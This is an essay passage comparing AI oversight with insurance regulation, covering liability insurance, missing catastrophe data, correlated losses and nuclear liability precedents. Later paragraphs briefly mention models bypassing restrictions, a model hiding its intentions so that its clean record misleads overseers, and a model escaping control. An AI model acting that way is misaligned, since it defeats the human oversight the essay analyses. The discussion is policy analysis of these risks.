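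Insurance examiners faced a human version of this problem when New York Life moved bonds off its books just for the year-end statement. The remedy was to follow transactions through the year. For AI, the equivalent is to read records of models' ordinary internal use, which only someone inside the company can do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) moved toward this by assessing whole companies, including how they used and monitored AI internally, instead of single models at release. The participating companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

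### Insurance without an experience table

Some people want insurers to do part of the examiner's job. If developers had to carry liability insurance, insurers would charge careless ones more and demand precautions before selling them cover. Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang made this case in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), proposing a cycle in which insurers write safety standards, auditors check companies against them, and insurers set premiums based on the results. Kvist and Dattani's company sells insurance for AI agents on this model.

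The difficulty is the lack of an experience table for catastrophes. Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without causing a $1 billion loss, which makes 20 company-years. If the yearly chance of such a loss is p, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)²⁰

If the yearly chance of a loss were 14 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of a clean record. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore consistent with any yearly chance up to about 14 percent, and the fair premium for $1 billion of cover could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $140 million. By contrast, the industry's 1961 life insurance table drew on five years of deaths at eighteen companies. AI models also change much faster than death rates, so a clean record for the models of 2024 is weak evidence about those of 2026.

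Losses that happen together are a separate problem. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same model, and each has a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million because of it. If the failures are independent, claims will almost never exceed 130 a year, so a premium of $13,000 each is enough. If one fault in the shared model causes every loss, the insurer owes $10 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. The $130 million in yearly premiums would cover just over 1 percent of that $10 billion.

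Insurers' reactions fit this arithmetic. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not one mistake that produced thousands of claims at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

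Insurers do cover smaller and more measurable failures. Since 2025 the start-up Armilla has sold policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer can test a chatbot's error rate before setting a price. AI developers have found less cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage that New York's law counts as a catastrophe.

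Scholars have proposed ways to manage without an insurance table for AI catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages for near misses, based on how much worse the outcome could easily have been. Developers would then pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe left them unable to pay. Cristian Trout proposed the same year that the government insure developers against the worst losses and charge each a fee based on surveys that reward experts for honest answers. The fee would depend on opinion, and experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty.

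Nuclear power offers a precedent. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents in 1957, when Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act. Private companies supplied $60 million of coverage per reactor, the government added $500 million, and the law capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Reactor owners later took over most of the government's share by agreeing to pay into a common fund after any large accident. That gives each owner a stake in how carefully the others operate, much as the FAIR plans made every insurer share the losses of the inner cities. But a few dozen companies own American reactors, and if only five AI developers shared a fund, each would owe $2 billion after a $10 billion loss.

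Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer even if they sold coverage for it. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they point to cyber insurance, where companies struggled to learn which precautions reduced losses and did little to improve their customers' security. Supporters can point to fire insurance. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, and its tests of electrical goods became a national standard. But fires were common, so insurers soon learned which wiring caused them.

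### Harm that falls on everyone at once

People also disagree about the wider analogy with insurance and credit because of this difference between common and rare losses. Apollo and Anthropic find it useful to borrow from auditing and banking. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to developing superhuman AI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers usually learn from failures, but that the first failure with a superhuman AI would leave nobody to learn from it. If they are right, nobody could compile an experience table for the worst outcome, and a remedy that improves after each scandal, as state insurance regulation did after 1905, would come too late.

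Nearly every remedy in the earlier disputes corrected harm after it happened. An insurer could raise a benefit, a credit bureau could delete an entry, and a parole board could rehear a case. Examination of insurers' reserves was the exception, because examiners looked for losses that had not yet happened. It also addressed harm to many people at once, since an insolvent life insurer failed all its policyholders. That makes it a better model for overseeing frontier AI than the remedies for individuals. However, when one insurer failed, other companies' policyholders were safe, and nobody could count on the harm being contained that way if a model escaped control.

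Examination can work the same way for AI only if smaller failures give warning of large ones. A life insurer's reserve ran down over years, and the shortfall was visible in its accounts long before the claims came due. The incidents of 2026 suggest that some AI failures also give warning, since models bypassed restrictions in ways that hurt few people and left records. Incident reporting and Weil's damages for near misses both depend on such warnings. A model able to hide its intentions might give none, and then a clean record would be weak evidence of safety.

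It also takes time to produce a warning and act on it. Massachusetts had ten years' warning before the International, a London life insurer, closed. METR spent eleven weeks gathering evidence about Anthropic's research, and its October review judged models from July. If AI has doubled the pace of progress inside the company, each month of delay now covers about two months of progress at the earlier rate, and an evaluator may be reporting on models the company has already replaced.
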